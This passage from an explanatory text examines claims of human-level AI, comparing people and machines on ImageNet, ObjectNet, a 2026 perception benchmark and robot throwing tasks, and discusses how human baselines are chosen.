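Both the network and the annotator had trouble with images that contained many objects, because it was hard to tell which object the label referred to. This accounted for 24 percent of the network's errors and 16 percent of the annotator's.

### The 2015 claim

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by He, Zhang and colleagues, reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent on the full test set. To their knowledge, this was the first published case of a program surpassing people on this challenge. Its lead over the annotator's 5.1 percent is equivalent to two or three of the 1,500 images the annotator labelled. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won the contest later that year with an error of 3.57 percent. The 2017 winner had an error of 2.25 percent, and the organisers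 then retired the classification contest.

The 4.94 percent error came from combining six networks. The best single network had an error of 5.71 percent on the validation images, which was still worse than the annotator's. People also do better in combination. Russakovsky and colleagues' two annotators both labelled a set of 204 images. They were both wrong on 2.4 percent of these, while GoogLeNet missed 4.9 percent. Counting only the images that both people missed is generous, since it assumes that someone can always tell which of them is right, but it shows how much the 2015 result depended on comparing a group of networks with one person.

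Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects. Their system got every image right in 113 of the 1,000 categories and could name a komondor or a coucal, a dog and a bird that most people could not identify. But it missed 49 percent of the letter openers, 38 percent of the spotlights and 36 percent of the restaurants.

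### A second comparison with five people

Five years later, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with more people and better marking. The work took a year.

The researchers started with the labels. For 40,683 images, they collected the best guesses of 72 programs published between 2012 and 2018, and three of the researchers decided which were correct. They found that 18.2 percent of the ImageNet validation images had more than one correct label. A picture labelled "desk" might also show a monitor and a coffee mug. An African elephant with tusks also belongs in the category "tusker", and a stretch of water could be a lakeshore or a seashore.

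Each test-taker then got a single guess, which counted as correct if it matched any of the right labels. By this measure, the programs typically scored 8.9 points higher than their top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than their top-5 accuracy. Allowing five guesses is too generous for some categories. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognizes a turtle can list all five and be marked correct without knowing which kind it is.

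Five of the researchers took the test. They practised on other ImageNet pictures, with extra sessions on difficult groups such as terriers and monkeys, wrote a guide to 431 of the categories, and got advice from a dog show judge. Each then labelled 2,000 images, taking a median of 26 seconds per image. Three of the five had seen the images while reviewing the labels, so the group waited six months before starting to train. Labeller E, one of the two who had never seen them, got the highest score on the original images.

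Half of the 2,000 images came from ImageNet's validation set and half from a newer test set, ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had built ImageNetV2 by following the original procedure as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they reported that programs' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percent on the new set.

| Test-taker | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Original, objects only (%) | New, objects only (%) |
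|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best program tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

The best program beat two of the five people on the original images but lost to all five on the new ones. The people's scores changed by less than one point between the two sets, while the program's fell by 5.9 points, even though its developers had trained it on a billion extra pictures from Instagram.

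People outperformed the programs most clearly on the 590 categories of inanimate objects and were weakest on animals. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 programs failed on 27 images, mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail. The human lead would have been larger if the test had contained fewer dogs, so "human-level" on ImageNet depends partly on the organisers' decision in 2012 to add so many dog breeds.

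Shankar and colleagues also estimated that their five labellers were 3 to 9 points better than the programs of early 2015. By this stricter measure, the 2015 announcement was premature. However, the five were unusually dedicated, and a person who had not spent weeks studying terrier breeds would score well below them. The programs in the table are also at least six years old, so their scores show where things stood in 2020.

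### Odd positions and distorted pictures

ImageNetV2 changed very little, since its images came from the same kinds of sources as the originals. Photographs shared online tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual places. A network trained on such photographs can learn shortcuts, for example that a metal object on a stove is probably a pan.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues set out to remove these regularities in *ObjectNet* (2019). They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, software chose at random one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A box drawn over the phone's camera view showed the worker how to turn the object. A teapot might end up on its side on a bed. The researchers collected 95,824 photographs and kept 50,000, covering 313 kinds of object. They often discarded a photograph because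 the worker did not own the object and had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

ObjectNet shares 113 categories with ImageNet, so Barbu and colleagues could compare how networks performed on the two sets. They tested well-known networks from AlexNet (2012) to the best of 2018 and found that performance dropped by 40 to 45 percent on ObjectNet. Newer networks did better than older ones on both sets, but the gap between the sets stayed large.

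The ObjectNet pictures are in some respects easier than ImageNet's, because the object is usually in the middle and rarely has anything in front of it. A few of the angles are hard for people as well, so part of the drop in accuracy may not reflect a difference between machines and people. But the drop does show that a network's ImageNet score was a poor guide to how well it would recognize objects in people's homes.

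Geirhos and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared people with many networks on 14 sets of distorted images. Some pictures were blurred, noisy or low in contrast, and others were photographs reduced to silhouettes or outlines. By then, the best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although the people had only a brief glimpse of each picture. The researchers found that much larger training datasets were one reason for the improvement.

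They also asked whether networks and people fail on the same images, which accuracy alone cannot show. Two test-takers who each get 90 percent right might miss exactly the same pictures or completely different ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 81 percent of the images and both wrong on 1 percent, and so would agree 82 percent of the time by chance. Error consistency measures agreement beyond that level:

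$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *c*exp is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means the mistakes overlap only as much as would be expected by chance, and 1 means the two miss exactly the same images.

Russakovsky and colleagues' counts from 2014 show how far a network's mistakes on ordinary photographs overlap with a person's. The first annotator and GoogLeNet both missed the same 30 of 1,500 images, compared with about five expected if their mistakes were unrelated. That gives a κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, of about 0.30. For the two human annotators, κ is about 0.23, though they had only 204 images in common. So on ImageNet the network's mistakes resembled a person's about as much as another person's did. This is less impressive than it sounds,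 because wrong labels and cluttered pictures cause mistakes by people and networks alike.

Geirhos and colleagues got a different result on distorted images, where the labels are clear but the objects are hard to see. People's mistakes were much more similar to one another's than to the networks', while networks of quite different designs tended to fail on the same pictures. The networks had caught up with people in accuracy but were probably still relying on different features of the image. Training on more data often made the networks' mistakes more like people's, but a gap remained.

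### Humanity's First Exam

The networks in all these studies had to choose from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, takes a picture and a written question and answers in words, so researchers can ask it how many objects there are, which one is in front, or where an arrow points. BLINK and NaturalBench, both from 2024, test this kind of basic perception.

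Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam*, with 544 questions that most people find easy. Of these, 316 include a picture and 228 are text only. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues at Google began with examples people had shared on social media of AI models making elementary mistakes. They sorted these by type and wrote new questions of each type. A question had to be simple to explain and solvable by common sense, and a wrong answer from a leading model had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants of each question that changed details such as names or layout but not the task.

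Four people tried each original question with nothing but pen and paper. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of the four got it right, and then removed those with faults such as an ambiguous picture. This left 136 of the 315 "families", each made up of one original question and three variants.

Eighteen models answered every question six times. The usual score is the share of answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a much stricter one, the chance that a model would be right every time if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. If a model gets *c* of its six answers to question *j* right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is a ratio of two binomial coefficients, and the family's score is the product over its four questions:

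$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Suppose a model answers each of the four questions six times and makes only one mistake, on the fourth question. It has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96 percent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to that question exclude the mistake, so its family score is one third.

| Model | Right on a single try (%) | Right on all 16 tries in a family (%) | Right on all 16 tries, vision families (%) |
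|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 4.1 |

The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try and averaged 86 percent on the strict score. Across all models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right on only some tries. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

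Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23 percent). Many wrong answers were close, including more than half of the counting mistakes. The models repeatedly had trouble with objects that partly hid one another, such as keys bunched on a ring. Many visual mistakes are to be expected when 58 percent of the questions include a picture, but the models were also less reliable on those questions. An AI model sorted the mistakes by cause, and a second model from another company classified 72 percent as visual.

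When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks. If a model has misread a picture, reasoning longer from that misreading does little good.

People showed the opposite pattern from the models. On the 315 original questions, people were most accurate on vision (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematical tasks (76 percent). On the final set, the models averaged 98 percent on mathematical questions and 83 percent on vision. Because the two sets contain different questions, only the order of the categories is comparable. When the questions were divided into narrower types, those that were harder for people also tended to be easier for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

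People no longer appear to be ahead on this test as a whole. An individual person answered 90.8 percent of the original questions in the final set correctly, while the best models scored 96 to 98 percent on the full set. The selection of questions also favoured people, because the researchers dropped those that people most often got wrong and kept only those that at least one model had got wrong.

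Nobody measured how consistent people are. If a person's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8 percent of the time would get all four questions in a family right only 68 percent of the time, even with a single try at each. This is a rough estimate, because people's errors are probably not independent and they would surely make fewer with more time. Still, the best models' 86 percent can be compared only with a perfect score, not with a measured human score for consistency.

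The gap between seeing and reasoning is also narrowing in the newest systems. Claude Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Claude Fable 5.1 on the vision families. GPT-6.2 Astra did almost as well on vision as on the whole test, and it came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished choosing questions that models would fail. Most of the pictures are AI-generated, however, so models might do better or worse on ordinary photographs.

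### Three meanings of "human-level"

A claim that a system recognises images at human level may mean that its average error on one dataset is no higher than people's. Machines have met that standard on ImageNet, in 2015 by the organisers' scoring and around 2020 by the stricter scoring of Shankar and colleagues. But a system can match people's average error while making different mistakes. For example, it might identify every breed of terrier but miss a third of the spotlights, and still have the same error rate as a person who is better at spotlights and worse at terriers.

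Equal robustness is a stronger claim: when pictures change in ways that hardly affect people, the system's accuracy must hold up as well as theirs. Testing this takes at least two sets of images and a human baseline on both. Shankar and colleagues ran such a test, and the networks of 2020 failed it. ObjectNet and the distorted pictures show why testing one kind of change is not enough, since a network can cope with blur and still fail to recognise a chair lying on its back. Kelly and colleagues' families of variants are a good test of how robust the models of 2026 are, but a robustness milestone would need people to answer all the variants too.

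Understanding a scene as well as a person does also requires recognizing how the things in it relate to one another. One ImageNet photograph shows a groom and a woman in a gown in front of a picket fence, and its official label is "picket fence". A program that gives this answer gets full marks whether or not it can tell that the picture is probably of a wedding. Even a perfect score on labels like these could not establish that a machine understands such a scene. Questions about the position and number of objects are a better test, and the best models now answer most of them correctly. A fuller test would ask what the people in the photograph are doing, why they are dressed that way and what is likely to happen next, and would score the answers against those of people looking at the same picture.

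## Robots throwing a ball at a target

Throwing a ball at a target requires a body, unlike filling in a blank or labeling a photograph, and the score depends on where a real ball lands.

Throwing appeals to test designers because the result is easy to score. They can record whether the ball hits the target and measure how far it misses by. Most children can throw a ball at a target before they can read. A throw also combines several abilities, since the thrower has to judge how far away the target is, choose a speed and direction, swing the arm and let go at the right moment.

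Roboticists have mostly used throwing to test learning methods, by seeing how quickly a robot improves with practice. Proposals for measuring general intelligence include similar physical tasks, such as Rohrer's ball and bullseye, and the ball corner in the preschool proposed by Adams and colleagues.

Physical tests also attract interest because of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec: machines often struggle with skills people find easy, yet easily do some things people find hard. Ma writes in *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* that high-level reasoning needs little computing power, while basic perception and movement need a lot. By that logic, a test any child can pass should be hard for a robot. Throwing a ball only partly fits the pattern, since a simple formula describes its flight well and a robot was hitting a target in 1988.

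### Aboaf's throwing arm

When people miss a target, they aim a little further next time if the throw was short and a little closer if it was long. In *Task-Level Robot Learning*, Aboaf (1988) used the same method to correct the aim of a robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

A small rubber ball sat in a hole at the end of the arm's last link. The link swung through half a circle in a vertical plane, and the ball flew out when the link began to slow down. The target was a plate 5.75 metres away.

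A chain of four models turned the distance into motor commands. The first calculated how fast the ball had to leave the arm at 45 degrees, accounting only for gravity. The second converted that speed into a rotation speed, the third into a joint angle for every instant of the swing, and the fourth into the turning force of the motor. None of the models was exact, and the first throw landed at 6.03 metres, 0.28 metres too far.

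Aboaf could have tried to improve the models, but the error had many possible causes, including air resistance and a slightly wrong release angle. Instead he left the models alone and changed the distance he fed into them, which he called the aim. If *a* is the aim, *h* the place where the ball lands and *T* the target, the rule is

$$a_{n+1} = a_n - (h_n - T)$$

After the first throw, the new aim was 5.75 − 0.28 = 5.47 metres. The second throw landed at 5.97 metres, still 0.22 metres too far, so the aim became 5.25 metres. The robot hit the target on the eighth throw, when it aimed at 4.78 metres, almost a metre short of the target.

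It took eight throws because changing the aim moved the landing point much less than the models predicted. Aboaf had the robot throw with a range of different aims and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope was 0.31, so bringing the aim one metre closer brought the landing point only 31 centimetres closer. Suppose a throw lands 10 centimetres too far. The rule brings the aim 10 centimetres closer, the next ball lands 3.1 centimetres closer, and 6.9 centimetres of error remain. If *e* is the error and *s* the slope, then

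$$e_{n+1} = e_n - s\,e_n = (1 - s)\,e_n = 0.69\,e_n$$

At this rate, an error of 28 centimetres shrinks to about 2 centimetres by the eighth throw. Individual throws do not follow the line exactly; for example, the second error was 0.79 times the first. The aims follow the line more closely. The first three were 0.97, 0.69 and 0.47 metres from the final value of 4.78, giving ratios of 0.71 and 0.68.

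The formula also shows which slopes make the rule work. With a slope of 1, the second throw would hit. With any slope between 0 and 2, the errors shrink, so even fairly crude models are good enough. With a slope of 2.5, each correction would overshoot, and each miss would be one and a half times as large as the last, on the opposite side of the target. Better models therefore speed up learning and reduce the risk that the misses grow.

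Aboaf's second method needed only five throws, because it estimated the slope from the robot's own throws. For this he replaced the aim with a simpler command, the duration of the swing. A slower swing gives a shorter throw. A swing of 138 milliseconds landed the ball 0.28 metres too far, and one of 143 milliseconds landed it 0.22 metres too far. Five extra milliseconds had removed 6 centimetres of error, so removing the other 22 should take about 18 more. The robot tried 160 milliseconds next. In symbols, with *c* for the command,

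$$c_{n+1} = c_n - e_n\,\frac{c_n - c_{n-1}}{e_n - e_{n-1}}$$

This is the secant method for finding where a function equals zero. It draws a line through the last two results and follows it to the point where the error would be zero.

The experiment demonstrates learning from practice elegantly, but it tested few of the abilities that make throwing attractive as a milestone. The robot did not have to see the target, because someone had already measured and entered the distance. Its camera recorded each landing, but a person read off the position. The robot never picked up the ball or chose when to let go of it. With the first method, it learned only one number, the right aim for one ball and one distance.

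### Five-ball juggling

Ploeger, Kshirsagar and Peters (2026), in *Task-Error Residual Learning for Real-Robot Five-Ball Juggling*, used nearly the same rule to get two robot arms to juggle five balls, which few people can do. They name Aboaf's later work on juggling as the closest precedent.

Their robot also starts from a ballistic formula and corrects it after each throw. It compares the ball's flight with the intended one, works out what error in the launch velocity would explain the difference, and subtracts most of that error from the next command:

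$$\mathbf{u}_{n+1} = \mathbf{u}_n - \alpha_n \mathbf{e}_n$$

Here **u** is the correction to the launch velocity, **e** is the measured error and α is a factor that shrinks over time, so that the robot does not keep adjusting to random variation. Both **u** and **e** have three components, one for each direction in space, whereas Aboaf's correction and error each had one.

An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed 120 throws, about 30 seconds of juggling, without a failure. In six series of ten attempts, the robot first succeeded with five balls on attempt 2.2 on average. It typically dropped a ball on the first attempt and completed the run on the second. People usually need years of practice to juggle five balls.

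In simulation, Ploeger and colleagues compared learners that received the direction and size of each miss with learners that received only the size. Learners that received both needed a handful of attempts if they also started from the ballistic formula. Those that received only the size needed about 12, even when they started from the same formula. A robot whose ball lands 20 centimetres too far left can correct its throw at once if it receives the direction of the miss, but has to experiment if it receives only the distance.

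The rule tolerated bad models here too. The researchers rotated the direction in which the robot made its corrections. Rotating it by 30 degrees did not affect the speed of learning, while 60 degrees slowed it down. At 90 degrees, the corrections no longer reduced the error and the robot failed.

The arms have funnels for hands, which hold the balls and guide them in when they land. A motion-capture system tracks the balls, but the robot uses the measurements only to adjust later throws, not to guide the current throw or catch. It juggles well because its movements are extremely repeatable, more so than a human juggler's. Once the corrections are right, balls land within about 22 millimetres of the same place. The robot could not pick a ball up off the floor, yet it would have met a milestone that required only juggling five balls for 30 seconds.

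The learning method is more general than the machines that use it. *Learning Dynamic Rope Manipulation Using Task-Level Iterative Learning Control* (Suresh and Atkeson, 2026) applies it to the flying knot, a trick in which one hand flicks a hanging rope so that it ties itself. Christopher Atkeson had supervised Aboaf's thesis. The robot succeeded within 10 trials on each of seven ropes, including a chain and a length of surgical tubing. After learning one rope, it usually needed only two to five trials to learn another.

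But people still decided which moment the robot should focus on correcting, whereas a child learning a trick has to work that out for herself. The robot failed when it tried to match every moment of a human demonstration equally. It succeeded once the researchers told it to match only the critical moment, when the rope strikes itself.

### TossingBot

Objects other than balls are harder for a robot to throw, because their flight depends on how the robot holds them. Zeng, Song and colleagues (2019), in *TossingBot*, give the example of a screwdriver. If the robot holds it near the tip, it swings forward as the arm moves and leaves the gripper faster than the gripper is moving. With a ping-pong ball, the difficulty is that the air slows it noticeably.

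TossingBot is an industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper. It picked objects out of a cluttered bin and threw them into boxes beyond its reach, each with an opening of 25 by 15 centimetres. The more than 80 objects included toy blocks, fake fruit and office supplies. Throwing was faster than placing, as the robot handled 514 objects an hour when it threw them and 432 when it placed them in a nearby box.

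As in the other robots, a formula supplies the first estimate. The robot always throws upwards at 45 degrees, so only the speed is left to choose. Without air resistance, the required speed is

$$\hat{v} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{g}{d + h}}$$

where *d* is the horizontal distance from the release point to the box, *h* is how far the opening lies below the release point, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a box one metre away at the same height, the speed is 3.1 metres per second.

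A neural network then corrects the speed given by the formula. Its input is a picture of the bin that includes the height of everything in it. For grips at every point in the picture and at 16 angles, it predicts how likely each grip is to work and how much the throwing speed should differ from the formula's. The robot uses the grip most likely to work and throws at the corrected speed.

Even a miss is useful for training. Suppose the robot throws a marker pen at 3.4 metres per second and it lands one metre away, at the height it was released from. The formula gives 3.1 metres per second for that distance, so the right correction for that pen in that grip is 0.3, whichever box the robot was aiming at. Zeng and colleagues also counted a grip as good only if the throw landed in the right box. In simulation, this taught the robot to prefer steady grips that made the throw predictable.

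Training took 15,000 attempts, or about 25 hours at the 608 grasps an hour that the robot later managed. People rarely had to put the objects back, because the boxes had no bottoms. When the bin was empty, the robot lifted the boxes and the objects slid down a slope into the bin.

The table shows how often the thrown objects landed in the right box. For the last column, the robot trained with four boxes and then threw into four boxes in other places.

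| Thrower | Familiar objects (%) | New objects (%) | New box positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with learned correction | 84.7 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| Formula alone | 61.3 | 58.5 | 62.2 |
| Network without the formula | 54.2 | 52.0 | 32.7 |
| People | not tested | 80.1 | not tested |

The network without the formula had been trained on the formula's answers, but it could not apply them to places it had not thrown to. With the formula built in, the robot lost less than a point when the boxes moved. A test that kept the boxes in the same place would have hidden much of the network's weakness.

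The human figure comes from 15 volunteers, most of them engineers, who stood in the robot's place and each threw 80 objects without practice. Their average was 80.1 percent, give or take 10.8, so the robot's lead of about two points is small next to the differences between people. The volunteers did worse than Zeng and colleagues had expected, mainly because they tired, and their accuracy fell after about the 20th object. Taller people did better, perhaps because their longer arms brought them closer to the boxes.

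It is unclear whether the comparison favours the robot, which had thousands of practice throws and never got tired, or the volunteers, who had been throwing things since childhood. The score leaves out failed grasps. With new objects, the robot picked something up on 73.2 percent of its tries and landed 82.3 percent of its throws in the right box, so only about 60 percent of its tries succeeded. People seldom fail to pick up a toy block, so Moravec's paradox applies better to the picking up than to the throwing.

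The difficulty of a throwing test depends heavily on the object. In simulation, the formula alone landed 98.6 percent of balls, 83.5 percent of cubes, 77.2 percent of rods and 70.4 percent of hammers. The learned correction added one percentage point for balls and 11 for hammers. A ball flies much the same way however the robot holds it, while a hammer's flight depends on where along the handle the robot grips it. A test that uses only balls therefore mostly measures whether the builders know some school physics, although real balls would be somewhat harder than simulated ones because the simulator left out air resistance.

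Throwing does test perception when the objects are more varied. When Zeng and colleagues looked inside the trained network, they found that it represented ping-pong balls as similar to one another and different from an orange wooden block of nearly the same colour. It had grouped objects by shape, and perhaps by how they fly, without being told what a ping-pong ball was.

### General-purpose models at the controls

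All of these robots were set up for one job. Other researchers connect robots to general-purpose AI models, which also write code and answer questions. These models became much better at controlling robots in 2026. Google DeepMind used its Gemini 4 Argon model to teach Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, to play cornhole, a game of tossing bags at a sloping board with a hole in it. The robot learned from a single video and made seven successful throws, according to the developers' account in Antipov (2026), *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*.

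This comes much closer to what people would call learning to throw than anything Aboaf's arm did. It is still a demonstration, because seven throws are too few to measure accuracy well. A robot that hits the target two times out of three would land all seven throws in about one of every 17 sets of seven.

Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) list the cornhole game among the surprising successes of models not built specifically for robots in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*. But they also tested Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations, first described in words and then acted out with a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in words, but often failed to understand their surroundings when they controlled the robot. In one scenario, a small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so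 they don't show how often this would happen in a real home, but they do show that a model's score in conversation is a poor guide to how well it can control a robot.

The best-documented tests of such models do not include throwing. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants. For each task, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

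OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra had a perfect score on playing the piano, adding numbers with an abacus and fitting a part to a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. But no model could reliably put a dish in a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 episodes. Although every model could walk the robot to its goal, Moravec's pattern is still visible, because a toddler can put a plate in a rack while adding with an abacus takes schooling.

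A test on real hardware comes a little closer to ball games. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot from the company XDOF. In one task, the robot tilts a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. The robot tries each task 30 times. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6 percent of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent two months later.

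These models are slow, which may be a problem for throwing because it depends on timing. In experiments described in 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a block into a bowl 19 times out of 20. But when it had to steer a walking four-legged robot directly, with 50 commands a second, it lasted only five seconds because it could not reason fast enough. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, names slow internet connections as another source of delay.

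Throwing demands little reaction speed, because a thrower can plan everything before the arm moves. Aboaf's robot arm finished its swing in about a seventh of a second, and neither it nor the juggling arms changed the planned motion during a throw. A language model can spend a minute working out the distance and the grip, then hand over to a fast conventional controller for the swing. Tests that Anthropic ran before GPT-6 Astra came out support this approach. Models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but they completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Catching a ball would be a better test of quick reactions, since the catcher cannot know in advance where the ball will go.

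Whether a general model or a specialised controller does better depends on the test and is changing from month to month. In October 2026, 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported that four leading general models had all lost to a purpose-trained controller on simulated jobs such as opening doors and pouring, but had beaten it at following instructions and judging where things are. In late November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system designed for robots. The two rankings use different tasks, but two stronger models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also came out between them.

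### How to exclude a catapult

The main weakness of the throwing test is that a catapult can pass it. If the ball, the target and the distance never change, an engineer can build a machine that hits every time without any general intelligence. Aboaf wrote that his robot arm catapulted the ball. To exclude such machines, the rules must specify at least five things.

The hardware has to be general. A hole that holds the ball or a funnel that catches it replaces part of what a person does with fingers and eyes. A workable rule would be that the same robot must also be able to do an unrelated job, such as opening a door, without new parts. It should also use its own cameras and measure the distance to the target itself.

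The objects have to be new to the robot, and they should not all be balls. TossingBot's results suggest including some objects that are heavier at one end, like hammers, and some light enough for air resistance to slow them. The testers should choose the objects on the day of the test.

The distances also have to be new, because otherwise a robot can store one setting for each target, which is roughly what TossingBot's network did without the formula.

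The test needs to limit the number of practice throws. Artificial Analysis' scheme of five practice rounds followed by new scenes would suit throwing well. The limit would be hard to enforce, though, because robots can also practise in simulation. Rao (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes how Google's model learned to work a pedal bin with a four-legged robot by first building a simulated copy of the bin to practise on. A robot could likewise throw a million simulated balls before its first real one.

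Human demonstrations are another way around the limit. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* is an interview with the designer of household tasks that robots mastered within months. Robots without force sensors managed to insert a key and spread peanut butter after people had steered them through such tasks hundreds of times, although he had assumed that both would require a sense of touch. Forbidding all earlier experience would be unfair, since human throwers have plenty. But the limit could cover every real or simulated throw that involves the test's objects and distances, and the developers could be required to disclose the robot's other experience.

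Finally, the instructions should be spoken and varied. "Throw the red cup into the box on the left" is trivial for a person, but any machine that can only throw would fail. Such instructions also test language and object recognition, which general models are much better at than physical tasks such as handling dishes.

None of the three best-documented throwing robots meets all five conditions:

| Condition | Aboaf's arm (1988) | TossingBot (2019) | Juggling arms (2026) |
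|---|---|---|---|
| General hardware | No, the ball sits in a hole | Mostly, a standard arm and gripper | No, funnels for hands |
| New objects | No | Yes | No |
| New distances | No | Yes | No |
| Few practice throws | Yes, eight or five | No, 15,000 attempts | Yes, about two attempts |
| Spoken instructions | No | No | No |

The robots that needed little practice had the easiest conditions, and TossingBot, which could handle new objects and places, needed the most practice. A person can handle new objects and places with little practice, so a good test would have to require robots to do the same.

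In such a test, a robot might enter a room it has not seen before, where testers have put ten unfamiliar objects on a table and three boxes on the floor, between two and five metres away. The robot gets five practice throws and then makes 20 scored ones. A tester names the object and the box before each throw. Untrained adults do the same from the same spot. With only 20 scored throws, they should not tire as TossingBot's volunteers did. The score is the share of all tries, including failed grasps, that end with the right object in the right box. Apollo, which learned cornhole from one video, would be a natural first candidate.

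## What human-level accuracy means and how it is measured

A robot that throws a ball better than a group of office workers might lose to them after they practice for a week, and would probably lose to professional basketball players. So "human-level" means little until the testers state whose scores they used, how they combined them, and how much time, practice, pay and help those people got.

### Whose score counts

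Suppose a machine answers 86 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. The human scores below are invented and are all for the same questions.

| Human baseline | Score (%) | Machine at 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained adults, average | 78 | Above |
| The same adults after a day's practice, average | 84 | Above |
| Majority vote of five practised adults | 91 | Below |
| Experts with five seconds per question, average | 82 | Above |
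| Experts with no time limit, average | 89 | Below |
| Best expert | 96 | Below |

The machine's developers could truthfully announce that it beats people, and a critic could just as truthfully reply that it doesn't.

The majority vote scores higher than the people who cast it because the others outvote one person's slip. If each of five people is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

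$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For *p* = 0.84 this is 97 percent. Real groups gain less because people tend to miss the same questions, which is why the table shows 91 percent. Voting is a good way to find the right answer, but using it for the human score compares a group of people with a single machine. The 2015 ImageNet claim had the opposite imbalance, since it compared six networks with one person.

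The best expert's score partly reflects luck. If ten equally good experts would each average 89 percent in the long run, the top score among them on a 100-question test would be about 94 percent by chance alone. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline, so no single expert needs to have reached that level on every task. Such a composite can be far above a typical person's score. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, each puzzle was solved by at least two people on the human panel, so the panel as a whole scores 100 percent, but on average people solved only 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted.

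The right human baseline depends on the claim. A machine that is claimed to be able to replace radiologists should be compared with radiologists. For general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, tested with the same instructions and tools as the machine. Researchers more often test people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students and collaborators, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026).

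That paper would replace the single human score with a scale based on the whole population. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0, and about one person in *B*ⁿ succeeds at level *n*. If *B* were 10, about one person in a hundred could answer a level-2 question. A machine would get a separate level for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. This is more informative than "human-level", but it requires good data on how rare each ability is, which convenience samples can't supply.

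### How testers have set the human score

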